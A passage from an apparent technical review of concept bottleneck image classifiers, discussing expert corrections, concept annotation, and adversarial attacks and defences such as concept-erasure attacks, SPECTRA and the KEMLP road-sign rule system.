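Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate with all ten corrected, as expected, since its head had learned from true values. Corrections made a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly less accurate because its neurons did not match their concepts closely enough. A model's accuracy before correction therefore doesn't reliably indicate how correction will affect it.

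The simulated expert was also never wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) relaxed this assumption in *Measuring What Matters*, using pictures of invented robots, each belonging to one of two types under a rule the researchers know exactly. A purely data-driven network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A plain bottleneck model with the right concepts started at 84.5% and reached 92.0% after perfect corrections. With an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, accuracy rose to 88.6% if the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% if the expert corrected every uncertain one. When most of the model's concept values are already right, a fallible expert who reviews all of them will introduce new errors.

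A large language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered the accuracy to 83.6%. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the one concept that the recogniser could not detect either. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful the corrections will be, because it matters more whether the expert is right where the concept bottleneck model is wrong.

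Skirzyński and colleagues also compared newer designs on the same robots. ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, rose from 86.8% to 90.2% after perfect corrections. ECBM, which learns concepts and labels in a single joint model, rose from 87.3% to 91.0%. Both scored higher than the plain bottleneck before corrections but lower after them, so the 2020 design can still outperform newer ones when it has the right concepts and a reliable expert.

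Dividing a task into concepts can improve performance even without corrections. In another test by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model had to decide whether a completed Sudoku board was valid, and could decline to answer when uncertain. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit once. The researchers required 99% accuracy on the boards a model answered. A plain bottleneck model could then answer 79.8% of boards, and a purely data-driven network only 2.6%, probably because the network had to learn the whole rule at once.

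When the researchers made the digits harder to read, the bottleneck model's share fell to 58.8%, although each concept reading became only a few points less accurate. Small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each reading has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24% of boards contain at least one wrong reading. At 3%, 56% do. An attacker who could slightly degrade every reading would benefit from the same accumulation of errors.

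### Who supplies the concepts

A concept bottleneck model depends on someone choosing the concepts and recording their values. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that annotating m concepts costs about m times as much as annotating one. As a result, few suitable datasets exist, and 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed used the same set of bird photographs.

The knee X-rays had the advantage that radiologists were already examining them. Two radiologists read the overall grade and the joint space, and a third settled certain disagreements, but only one read the other concepts. The original study also recorded most concepts only for patients who had reached a certain severity, and Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero. The two mildest grades then had nearly identical concept values, so the researchers merged them into one, changing the task because of the available annotations.

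For the birds, crowdworkers without expert training judged 312 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs. Only one person annotated each photograph, and people used different words for the same thing, such as a "red" or a "rufous" belly. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow received the label "black wings". The researchers then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

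A majority vote removes many individual errors, but it also labels a bird as having a red belly when the belly is out of view, and it erases differences between males and females. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-wide labels matched the original annotations for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and for only about 84% where annotators had been certain. A model that scores 95% on the species-wide labels must therefore be predicting some concepts that are not visible in the photograph, presumably by recognising the species first.

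To see how much the concepts could explain, Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the original yes-or-no annotations. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with over 70% for bottleneck models that saw the photographs. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and yes-or-no labels leave out gradations visible in a photograph. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the bottleneck models' predicted concept values carry information beyond the concepts' stated meaning, which is known as concept leakage.

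Having other AI models propose and label the concepts is cheaper than having people do it. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed suggestions that were too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training images. They replaced human labels with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. They trained each neuron so that its activity across the training images followed CLIP's scores for its concept, and dropped neurons that followed the scores poorly. They then trained a linear head with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

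This took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor. The resulting model was 74.3% accurate on the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a model with 4,505 concepts was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network. The second question to GPT-3 is worrying for robustness, though, because the things most commonly seen around a stop sign include roads and street corners, and expert concepts were supposed to stop the model from relying on these. Oikarinen and colleagues left this question out for the birds but used it elsewhere.

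Correcting the concepts of a model trained on automatic labels can make it less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a label-free bottleneck on the robots, using concepts that a person might choose but labels from CLIP. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, on a task with two possible answers, when the researchers replaced all of its uncertain concept values with the correct ones. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they merely rounded the model's own values to 0 or 1. The head must have been relying on fine differences between the values, which any correction destroys. Marra and colleagues also warn that label-free models may inherit mismatches in meaning from the models that supply their labels.

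### Feedback from fraud analysts

JOEL, a fraud-detection system from the company Feedzai, learns from automatically generated labels and a small amount of expert feedback. Like a jointly trained bottleneck, it predicts concepts such as "suspicious payment" and passes them to a layer that classifies the transaction as fraudulent or not. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues started with 9.3 million transactions from an online retailer. They generated labels by linking the retailer's existing hand-written rules to concepts. For example, if a customer had tried several different cards in the past week, the transaction received the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".

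Passing the concepts to the decision layer seems to have helped JOEL detect fraud. Balayan and colleagues trained 71 versions of JOEL and 71 versions of a network that predicted concepts and fraud in parallel. Only one of the 15 best fraud detectors was a parallel network.

Three certified fraud analysts then labelled 1,561 transactions with both a decision and the concepts behind it. The researchers used 1,000 of these to retrain the model and 561 to test it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random transaction with a given concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The mean AUC across the concepts rose from 0.5393 to 0.6125, a relative gain of 13.57%.

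The gain was uneven across concepts. "Suspicious items" improved from 0.29 to 0.71, but four of the twelve concepts got worse, including "good customer history", which fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Simple averages of the twelve listed values are 0.533 and 0.597, slightly lower than the reported means. The gain between these averages is about 12%, and more than half of it comes from "suspicious items". Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts had different ideas of what some concepts meant.

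Before the feedback, the model had a mean AUC of 0.8446 on labels derived from the rules but did little better than guessing on the analysts' labels. It had apparently learned to predict when the old rules would apply, which differs considerably from what an analyst finds suspicious. Feedback narrowed the gap somewhat, but this only shows that JOEL predicted the concepts better, not that it detected more fraud or became more robust to attack.

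### Letting information pass around the concepts

A strict bottleneck cannot make up for a concept missing from the list. In the traffic-sign example, a yield sign and a speed limit sign both lack an octagonal shape, a red background and the word STOP. Their concept values are both (0, 0, 0), so no task head can tell them apart. With k yes-or-no concepts, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested a case using celebrity photographs with 256 classes but only six concepts, which allow at most 64 combinations. Complete lists are hard to compile, and sometimes nobody knows what they would contain, so designers may be tempted to let the head use other information from the image.

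The simplest way is to connect the image directly to the head. According to Koh and colleagues, this prevents people from cleanly correcting a single concept, because the direct connection may carry information about the same concept. Another way is to add neurons without assigned concepts to the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this made models more accurate but that correcting concepts then had little effect.

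Their own design, the concept embedding model, attaches the extra information to the concepts. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, c⁺ for the case that the concept is present and c⁻ for the case that it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes a mixture to the head:

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Suppose that for "octagonal" the lists are c⁺ = (2.0, 0.5) and c⁻ = (−1.0, 0.3), and that p = 0.1. The head receives (−0.7, 0.32). If a person corrects p to 1, the head receives (2.0, 0.5). The first number changes a lot, so the head can use it to determine whether the sign is octagonal. The second number depends on the image but barely on the concept, so the network can use it for something else, such as whether the sign is a triangle.

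Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced p with the true value a quarter of the time during training so that the head would respond to corrections. On the celebrity photographs, the model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts, and it benefited from corrections.

The drawback is that the concept probabilities no longer fully account for the model's answer. Saralajew and colleagues tried to predict the bird species from the probabilities of a concept embedding model alone. They succeeded for 69.7% of the birds, while the model was right for 76.9%. When they trained the model on the original annotations instead of the majority votes, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%. A person who checks the listed concepts would miss the other information the model uses, and an attacker could try to change that information without changing any concept.

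The extra information is useful as long as new cases resemble the training data. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by replacing the concept "pointed or flat feet", which matters for a robot's type, with six specific foot shapes. The test robots also had four other foot shapes, so every foot concept was false for 40% of the robots. Without corrections, the plain bottleneck was 77.6% accurate and the concept embedding model 85.8%. With perfect corrections, the embedding model still reached only 87.6%, and none of the designs was more accurate than the purely data-driven network.

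The embedding model did contain the missing information. A separate classifier trained on robots with the new foot shapes could use the embeddings to tell pointed feet from flat ones 99% of the time. But the network had encoded the new shapes differently from the familiar ones, and the head had learned to use only the familiar encodings. After perfect corrections, the plain bottleneck correctly classified 77% of the robots with new foot shapes, and 91% with the general concept back on the list.

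## Are concept bottlenecks harder to fool?

An attack on a purely data-driven image classifier succeeds if it changes the answer. A concept bottleneck model also shows the concepts behind its answer, so an attacker can target the concepts or the answer, and can sometimes change one without changing the other. According to *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), nobody has comprehensively verified the common belief that interpretable models are more robust. Existing studies tested attacks on different targets, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

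### Attacks on the answer and attacks on the concepts

The most direct evidence that bottlenecks are harder to fool comes from Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024). *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* compares bottleneck models with standard convolutional networks, a common type of purely data-driven image classifier. The bottleneck models were more robust, most clearly with sequential training, in which the concept recogniser never learns from errors in the final answer. Adversarial training generally helped both kinds of model, though by different amounts.

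Zhang, Hu and colleagues later pointed out in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) that Rasheed and colleagues scored only the final class, and that the advantage appeared under weak to moderate attacks. The proposed explanation is that a bottleneck filters out variation that doesn't matter for the task, as the argument for expert concepts predicts. But the restriction to weaker attacks is a reason for caution, because the "robust" training sets that Crawford and colleagues tested also helped against weak attacks and did almost nothing against attacks of size 8/255.

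Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, asked whether an attacker can change the concepts while the class stays the same. This could do harm by itself. If a model grades a knee X-ray correctly but falsely reports large bone spurs, a doctor might prescribe expensive medicine or even surgery. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that increases

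α · (score of the original class) + β · (change in the targeted concepts)

and it stops if the class changes or δ reaches a size limit. Sinha and colleagues used three versions. Erasure pushes a concept that the model considers present below the threshold of 0.5. Introduction pushes absent concepts above it. Confounding does both at once.

They attacked models for the bird photographs, the knee X-rays and a set of handwritten digits with 12 concepts. They drew 500 random test images from each dataset and skipped those that the model already got wrong. On the birds, erasure removed 66% of the targeted concepts from a jointly trained model and 56% from a sequentially trained one. The figures were 67% and 44% on the digits, and 62% and 54% on the X-rays, where a concept counted as removed if its value changed by more than 2. After confounding, the jointly trained bird model's new and original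 concept lists shared only about a fifth of their combined entries.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts more vulnerable, probably because the recogniser learns spurious links between the concepts and the label. This agrees with Rasheed's result for sequential training, except that confounding changed the concept values on the X-rays by 1.06 on average in the sequential model and by only 0.57 in the joint one.

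The perturbations may also have been large. For the birds, the limit was 0.2 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the formulas, this is 51/255, over six times the usual 8/255. The erasure attack could change each value by only half as much, since it took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001. The limits for the digits and X-rays, 30 and 10, can't be on the same scale, so it is hard to compare these attacks with those in other studies.

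As a defence, Sinha and colleagues applied adversarial training to the concepts, using perturbations that made the concept predictions as wrong as possible. They trained the recogniser alone for the first half, then both parts together for the second. Against this model, erasure succeeded on 23% of bird concepts and 1% of X-ray concepts. However, the model misidentified 28% of the birds, compared with 19% for the ordinary joint model, and its error on the X-ray grades rose from 0.38 to 0.45.

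In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) tried to change the class while keeping the concepts the same. They modified projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. At each step, their version checks whether any concept is close to changing. If one is, it cancels or reverses the changes to the pixels responsible.

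This can work because the task head usually receives graded values, while a person sees only "present" or "absent". Take the stop-sign head from earlier, with weights 3, 2 and 4 and the constant 6. If the recogniser gives all three concepts a value of 0.9, the score is

3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9 − 6 = 2.1

and the probability of a stop sign is 0.89. Suppose an attacker lowers all three values to 0.6. The score falls to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, so the model no longer predicts a stop sign. But every concept is still above 0.5, and the list still reads "octagonal, red, carries the word STOP".

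On the birds, the attack succeeded on 57.4% of images, compared with 16.2% for PGD. Opsahl and Antun counted a success only if the class changed and all the concepts stayed the same, so the 16.2% excludes images on which PGD changed the class but also changed a concept.

The bird result is also less worrying than it looks, because the model had barely learned the concepts. It got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong on about half the photographs, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing, since most concepts are absent from most birds. They also tested artificial images of two geometric shapes, with concepts such as the colour of the shapes and their outlines, and here the models did learn the concepts. The attack succeeded on 35.5% of images with five concepts and 26.6% with nine, in both cases about four percentage points more than PGD. A fair number of images were therefore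 vulnerable even when the models had learned the concepts, but the special attack was only slightly more effective than PGD.

Engineers could block this attack completely by rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 before the head receives them. The same list would then always produce the same answer, and an attacker would have to flip at least one concept to change it. Rounding would likely reduce accuracy somewhat, since many heads rely on the graded values.

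| Study | An attack succeeds if | Purely data-driven model tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | the class changes | Yes | Bottlenecks more robust, especially with sequential training |
| Sinha and colleagues | concepts change and the class does not | No | Erasure removes 66% of targeted bird concepts with joint training, 56% with sequential |
| Opsahl and Antun | the class changes and concepts do not | No | Succeeds on 57.4% of birds, 26.6% to 35.5% of shapes |

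These results don't strictly contradict each other. A bottleneck could protect the final answer better than a standard network does and still display concepts that an attacker can easily manipulate. But the two attacks on concepts undermine the hope that a person could detect an attack by reading the concept list.

### Two kinds of attack on the same models

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the conflict with a single set of experiments, published in September 2026. They compared a standard classifier with a bottleneck that uses the same backbone, the large pretrained network that extracts features from an image. In most tests the backbone was the widely used ResNet-50. The bottleneck was post-hoc, which means that engineers leave the backbone unchanged and add a small layer that translates its features into concept values.

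A generator produced all the test images, each from a list of random numbers called the latent code z. Partway through, the generator has a layer with two numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The researchers could alter a picture in two ways. A latent perturbation adds a small δ to z, which changes the whole picture gradually. A concept perturbation swaps the two numbers for one or more concepts, so that a bird with black wings should come out with wings of another colour.

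Zhang and colleagues used 15 concepts for the bird generator and 18 for the other dataset, RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They kept only the generated pictures on which both classifiers agreed, and took the shared answer as correct. The flip rate is the share of pictures for which a perturbation changes this answer. The table gives some of the results for birds.

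| Test on generated birds | Standard classifier | Post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, random latent change of size 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Flip rate, one random concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Flip rate, five random concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Average certified latent radius (noise level 0.1) | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| Robust accuracy, latent attack of size 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
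| Robust accuracy, latent attack of size 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Robust accuracy, concept attack of size 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Robust accuracy, concept attack of size 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

Random changes flipped the bottleneck's answer slightly more often at all nine strengths tested. After a correction for the nine comparisons, only the difference with five swapped concepts remained statistically significant. Even that difference is weak evidence about bottlenecks in general, because the five repeats used different samples of pictures but the same trained models. On RIVAL-10, both models' answers hardly ever changed.

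The number of altered concepts poorly predicted whether the bottleneck's answer would change. A latent perturbation of size 0.5 altered about three concepts in the generated birds and flipped the answer 87.8% of the time, while directly swapping five concepts flipped it 80.1%. The flip rate was more closely related to how far the bottleneck's own concept values moved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the head relies mainly on the concepts that matter for the task, so it can ignore changes to the others.

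For the certificates, they used randomised smoothing and added the noise to the latent code. If the top class wins a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up wins p_B, no latent change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed answer, where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.13. In practice, the shares are estimates from 1,000 noisy copies, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence. The standard classifier had larger average radii on the birds at every noise level.

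A second certificate covers swapped concepts. It uses noisy copies in which each concept is swapped independently with probability ρ. Suppose ρ is 5% and an attacker swaps one concept. That swap appears in only 5% of the noisy copies of the original picture, but in 95% of the copies of the altered one. The original's copies are therefore weak evidence about the altered picture, and certifying the original against a single swap requires the classifier to predict the same class for more than about 97.4% of its copies. Hardly any birds met this threshold. The average certified number of swaps was at most 0.009 for the standard classifier and 0.002 for the bottleneck, so neither model had a useful guarantee.

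The results were different under deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked the whole chain from generator to classifier with APGD-CE, a gradient attack included in AutoAttack. The bottleneck kept the right answer nearly three times as often under the stronger latent attack, but it did worse under concept attacks. If this test used 200 pictures, as the others did, the three-point gap under the stronger concept attack could easily be due to chance, but the other gaps are harder to attribute to chance.

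From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts a model's sensitivity instead of removing it. The bottleneck filters out some latent changes, which would explain Rasheed's results, but it also exposes the model to attacks through its concepts, which would explain Sinha's. This explanation is plausible but rests on analogy, because Sinha and colleagues changed the pixels of real photographs and left the class unchanged, whereas the concept attack here changes a generator's concept values and succeeds if the class changes. Zhang and colleagues reran neither earlier experiment.

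Their latent results also seem to conflict. The bottleneck was slightly less stable than the standard classifier under random noise and had smaller certificates, yet it withstood the deliberate attack better. This is possible, since average and worst-case changes differ. But gradient masking would produce the same pattern, since it doesn't affect results under random noise, and a single gradient attack cannot rule it out.

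A more basic problem is that a changed answer is not always a mistake. If the generator changes the colour of a bird's wings, the picture may now show another species, and a good classifier should change its answer. With ten of 15 concepts swapped, an unchanged answer would be strange. Ma and Ying count an example as adversarial only if a teacher is certain that the model is wrong, and nobody asked people what the altered pictures showed. The flip rates therefore measure how easily an answer changes, which is only partly a measure of robustness.

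### Similar classes and longer concept lists

The contrast between the birds and RIVAL-10 suggests that the task matters more than the architecture. To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept RIVAL-10's 18 concepts and added classes that a language model had picked as similar or dissimilar to the original ten. With ten similar classes, a latent perturbation of size 0.5 changed 9.9% of the standard classifier's answers and 7.4% of the bottleneck's. With ten dissimilar classes, the figures were 0.6% and 0.8%.

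They infer that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes resemble each other, provided that engineers choose the concepts carefully. Two of their own results cast doubt on this. When they repeated the test with ten similar classes on another backbone, DenseNet-161, the perturbation changed 9.1% of the standard classifier's answers and 12.2% of the bottleneck's. Bird species also resemble each other closely, and the bottleneck was slightly less stable than the standard classifier on the bird data. Both kinds of model do seem to be more stable when the classes are very different.

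The certificates followed no clear pattern either. When each concept had a 10% chance of being swapped and there were ten similar classes, the average certified number of swaps was 0.91 for the bottleneck and 0.83 for the standard classifier. With ten dissimilar classes, the averages were 0.90 and 0.96, respectively.

To study vocabulary size, the researchers used a language model to extend the original 18 concepts to 27 and 36. They then swapped ten concepts at random.

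| Number of concepts | Standard classifier: flip rate | Post-hoc bottleneck: flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

With 27 concepts, the bottleneck was slightly more stable, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between samples of pictures. With 36 concepts, it was slightly less stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that swapping some of the 27 concepts had little effect because they were redundant, while the longer list added correlated concepts that made the bottleneck's representation less stable.

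The standard classifier doesn't use concepts, yet its flip rate (first column) also rose and then fell, so changing the vocabulary must have changed the perturbations themselves. Ten swaps are more than half of 18 concepts but only 28% of 36, and swapping a concept such as "has wheels" presumably alters a picture more than swapping a minor one. Only the gap between the two models' flip rates is evidence about the bottleneck's effect, and that gap was under half a percentage point at every vocabulary size.

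The study also included PixPNet, another interpretable model, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. But its answers on the birds changed more often than the standard classifier's in all four reported settings. With a latent noise level of 0.1, for instance, PixPNet's flip rate was 44.0%, compared with 39.2% for the standard classifier.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs may behave differently from generated ones, that bottlenecks trained end to end may behave differently from post-hoc ones, and that their tests don't replace attacks on pixels. The second limit matters most to the case for expert concepts, because a post-hoc bottleneck receives features that the network learned without concepts, including any fragile patterns among them. The experiments therefore test whether a concept layer protects an existing network, not whether training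 with concepts would produce a better one.

### A distance too large for the space

A defence called SPECTRA, published in May 2026, seems at first to make concept attacks practically impossible. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, trained bottleneck models on 15 of the bird species, with all 312 original attributes as concepts and a linear head. The main measure of robustness is the smallest change to the concept values that would change the answer. For a linear head, the distance from the current concept values to the boundary between the true class y and another class t is

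(score of y − score of t) ÷ ‖w_t − w_y‖

where w_t and w_y are the weights that the head uses for the two classes. SPECTRA adds a term to the training objective that rewards large distances. According to the abstract, the distance rose from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline.

| Weight of the SPECTRA term | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
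| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The two claims in the abstract describe different models. The model with a distance of over 4,200 was 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The setting that Sridhar recommends, 0.083, reduced accuracy by only two points, but its reported distance was 14.30.

Neither number can be what it appears to be. Every concept value lies between 0 and 1, so the values for one photograph are a point in a cube with 312 dimensions and sides of length 1. The points furthest apart in this cube are opposite corners, which differ by 1 in every dimension. The distance between them is

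√(312 × 1²) ≈ 17.7

If the model classifies one photograph as an albatross and another as an auklet, replacing the first photograph's concept values with the second's changes the model's answer. The size of this change is at most 17.7, so no photograph can have a minimal distance of 4,249.58 as long as the model gives at least two different answers.

The true limit on the average is half as large. Suppose the model's answer stays the same within a distance r₁ of the albatross's point, and within r₂ of the auklet's. These regions can't overlap, because a point in both would have two answers, so r₁ + r₂ is at most 17.7 and their average is at most about 8.8. A model that is 70.2% accurate on 15 species with similar numbers of photographs can't give the same answer to more than half of the photographs, so we can pair up photographs with different answers (leaving one out if the number is odd)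 and apply the same limit to each pair. Even 14.30 is therefore too large to be an average of these distances.

Sridhar calls the reported figure a "relative perturbation norm" but does not define "relative". The figure seems to be in the same unit as the minimal distance, because in each row it is about 1 divided by the average "attackability", which Sridhar defines as 1 divided by the minimal distance. At the recommended setting, for example, the attackability is 0.070, and 1/0.070 ≈ 14.3.

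The excess most likely comes from how the algorithm searches for the smallest change. By default, it looks for a point where the target class beats each of the 14 others by the same tiny amount, so that all 15 classes are nearly tied. An attacker only needs one wrong class to overtake the rest, which usually takes a much smaller change. If the classes have similar weights, the near-tie may lie thousands of units outside the cube, at concept values that no photograph can produce.

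Training can also increase such distances without making the model safer. For example, a head with a single concept might predict "stop sign" whenever 0.001 × octagonal + 1 is positive. Its prediction changes only if the value of "octagonal" falls below −1,000. By this measure the head is extremely hard to attack, but only because the concept has almost no effect on the prediction. This may be part of what happened here, since accuracy fell to 46.0% at the strongest setting. It can't be the whole explanation, because a head that used none of the concepts would be right for only about one in 15 birds.

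Even if the distance between concept values were measured correctly, it would reveal little about how much the pixels must change. Sridhar proves that changing the concepts by d requires changing the pixels by at least d/L, where L is the largest factor by which the recogniser can magnify a change. The paper reports no value for L. If L were 1,000, a concept distance of 14.30 would guarantee a pixel change of at least only 0.0143, which is smaller than the change from altering one colour value in the whole photograph by 4 steps out of 255. The paper shows two attacked photographs on which the SPECTRA model's answer stayed the same, but it doesn't report robust accuracy. It therefore gives no good evidence that the defence works, although a correctly measured version of the idea might be worth testing.

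### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies can establish whether expert concepts make a model harder to fool. A better experiment would compare a concept bottleneck with a purely data-driven model that has the same backbone, starting parameters and training images. If researchers use adversarial training, they would need to apply it to both models, with perturbations of the same size. They would also need to train the whole network, repeat the training several times, and report accuracy on unaltered photographs.

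The result would be easier to interpret with a third model that predicts both the concepts and the class from the same features, without using the concepts to predict the class. If this model were as robust as the bottleneck, the benefit would come from the concept labels and not from the bottleneck itself.

The attacks should be adaptive and should alter the pixels of real photographs, within limits small enough that people would still give the same answer. Gradient masking could easily occur at the bottleneck, because many recognisers use the logistic function to turn scores into values between 0 and 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. When the recogniser is that confident, the gradient that reaches the pixels through that concept is about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5, and an ordinary gradient attack may stall. An adaptive attacker could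 target the scores before the logistic function, or make adversarial images using the purely data-driven model and try them on the bottleneck. Robust accuracy should be taken as the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

Researchers should also score the class and the concepts separately. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, point out that current attacks test only whether the final class changes, for example from "stop sign" to "not a stop sign", and argue for attacks on properties that involve concepts as well. With both scores, each attacked photograph falls into one of four groups:

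| | Concepts still correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class still correct | The attack fails | The answer is right but the explanation is false |
| Class wrong | The explanation hides the attack | Checking the concepts could reveal the attack |

Suppose two concept bottleneck models each have a robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 photographs. In the first, all 400 errors come with a visibly wrong concept, such as a stop sign listed as triangular. In the second, all 400 come with a correct concept list. The models have the same score on the usual measure, but a person who checks the concepts could catch every error in the first and none in the second.

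## Do expert rules catch manipulated inputs?

A concept bottleneck model derives its answer from its concepts, so an attacker who changes the concepts can usually change the answer too. Another design uses an ordinary classifier, which predicts the answer directly from pixels, and adds separate detectors for a few concepts. Expert rules specify which combinations of outputs are possible. Suppose stickers make the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit", while one detector still finds an octagon and another the word STOP. No speed limit sign has either, so at least one output must be wrong. The system can then reject the photograph or use the detectors' outputs to correct the answer.

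### A stop sign in log-odds

To correct an answer, the system has to weigh conflicting readings against each other. Log-odds are convenient for this because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. A probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose the main classifier is right about whether a sign is a stop sign 95% of the time, and the octagon and word detectors each point to the right answer 85% of the time. Their weights are

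ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the main classifier

ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for each detector

If half of all signs are stop signs, the system adds the weight of every reading that points to a stop sign and subtracts the weight of every reading that does not. For a photograph of a real stop sign, this gives:

| What the attacker has fooled | Total log-odds | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.94 + 1.73 + 1.73 = 6.40 | 99.8% |
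| The main classifier | −2.94 + 1.73 + 1.73 = 0.52 | 63% |
| The main classifier and one detector | −2.94 − 1.73 + 1.73 = −2.94 | 5% |

The two detectors together outweigh the main classifier, although neither could alone. If the attacker fools both the main classifier and one detector, the attack succeeds by a wide margin. Adding the two detectors therefore raises the number of readings an attacker must change from one to two.

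This system is right whenever at least two of its three readings are right, which happens for 96.5% of ordinary photographs. If a perturbation always fools the main classifier but doesn't affect the detectors, the classifier alone has a robust accuracy of zero, while the system is right whenever both detectors are, or 0.85² ≈ 72% of the time. If the perturbation also reduces each detector's accuracy to 60%, the system's accuracy falls to 36%.

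Adding the detectors' weights is valid only if their errors are independent. If the two detectors always made the same mistakes, the second would add no information, and their combined weight should be 1.73 instead of 3.46, which would not be enough to outweigh the main classifier. It is even more important to the defence that perturbations that fool the main classifier rarely fool the detectors. This is doubtful, because all three read the same pixels. Crawford and colleagues found that almost every attack of size 8/255 on one network also affected other copies of it. Detectors that perform a different task or use a different method, such as tracing edges, may share fewer weaknesses, provided they don't share poisoned training data. But an attacker who knows about the detectors can search directly for a perturbation that lowers the total.

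### Correcting a classifier of German road signs

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system of this kind called KEMLP. It combines a main classifier with detectors for a sign's colour, shape and content. It uses two kinds of rule. Preventive rules state what a sign must have, such as "every stop sign is octagonal". Permissive rules state what is enough to identify a sign, such as "anything that carries the word STOP is a stop sign". KEMLP learns a weight for each rule from data.

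The right weights depend on how often attacks occur. If half of all photographs are attacked and the main classifier gets all of those wrong, its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 47.5%. Its log-odds are then −0.10, so the system should give it almost no weight. Defenders rarely know in advance what share of photographs will be attacked. Gürel and colleagues represented this share with a parameter β, using different values for stickers, pixel perturbations and natural disturbances such as fog. They also report that KEMLP outperformed the main classifiers across 46 attacks and disturbances when β was fixed at 0.5.

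They prove that, under certain conditions, more detectors make the system more accurate. Suppose the main classifier is useless on average and there are n detectors for each form of rule. Each supports the correct answer with probability α when its rule applies and wrongly supports the same answer with probability ε when it does not. The accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²)

The published exponent is twice the correct one because the proof counts n independent readings where there are 2n. With α = 0.85, ε = 0.15 and ten detectors of each kind, the corrected formula gives at least 99.3%. The proof allows attacks to make detectors less accurate, but it assumes that their errors remain independent on attacked photographs, which is a strong assumption for 20 detectors that read the same pixels.

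In one experiment, Gürel and colleagues digitally added the stickers from Eykholt and colleagues to 40 photographs of American stop signs. The ordinary classifier recognised two of the signs, and KEMLP recognised 35. A classifier trained on images with small adversarial patches recognised 36 without any rules. However, its accuracy fell to 28.8% against pixel perturbations of 8/255, while KEMLP with an ordinary main classifier was 71.8% accurate. The rules therefore had the advantage of helping against several kinds of attack.

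The next table gives accuracy on 12 kinds of road sign under pixel perturbations. The adversarially trained classifier had practised on perturbations of 8/255.

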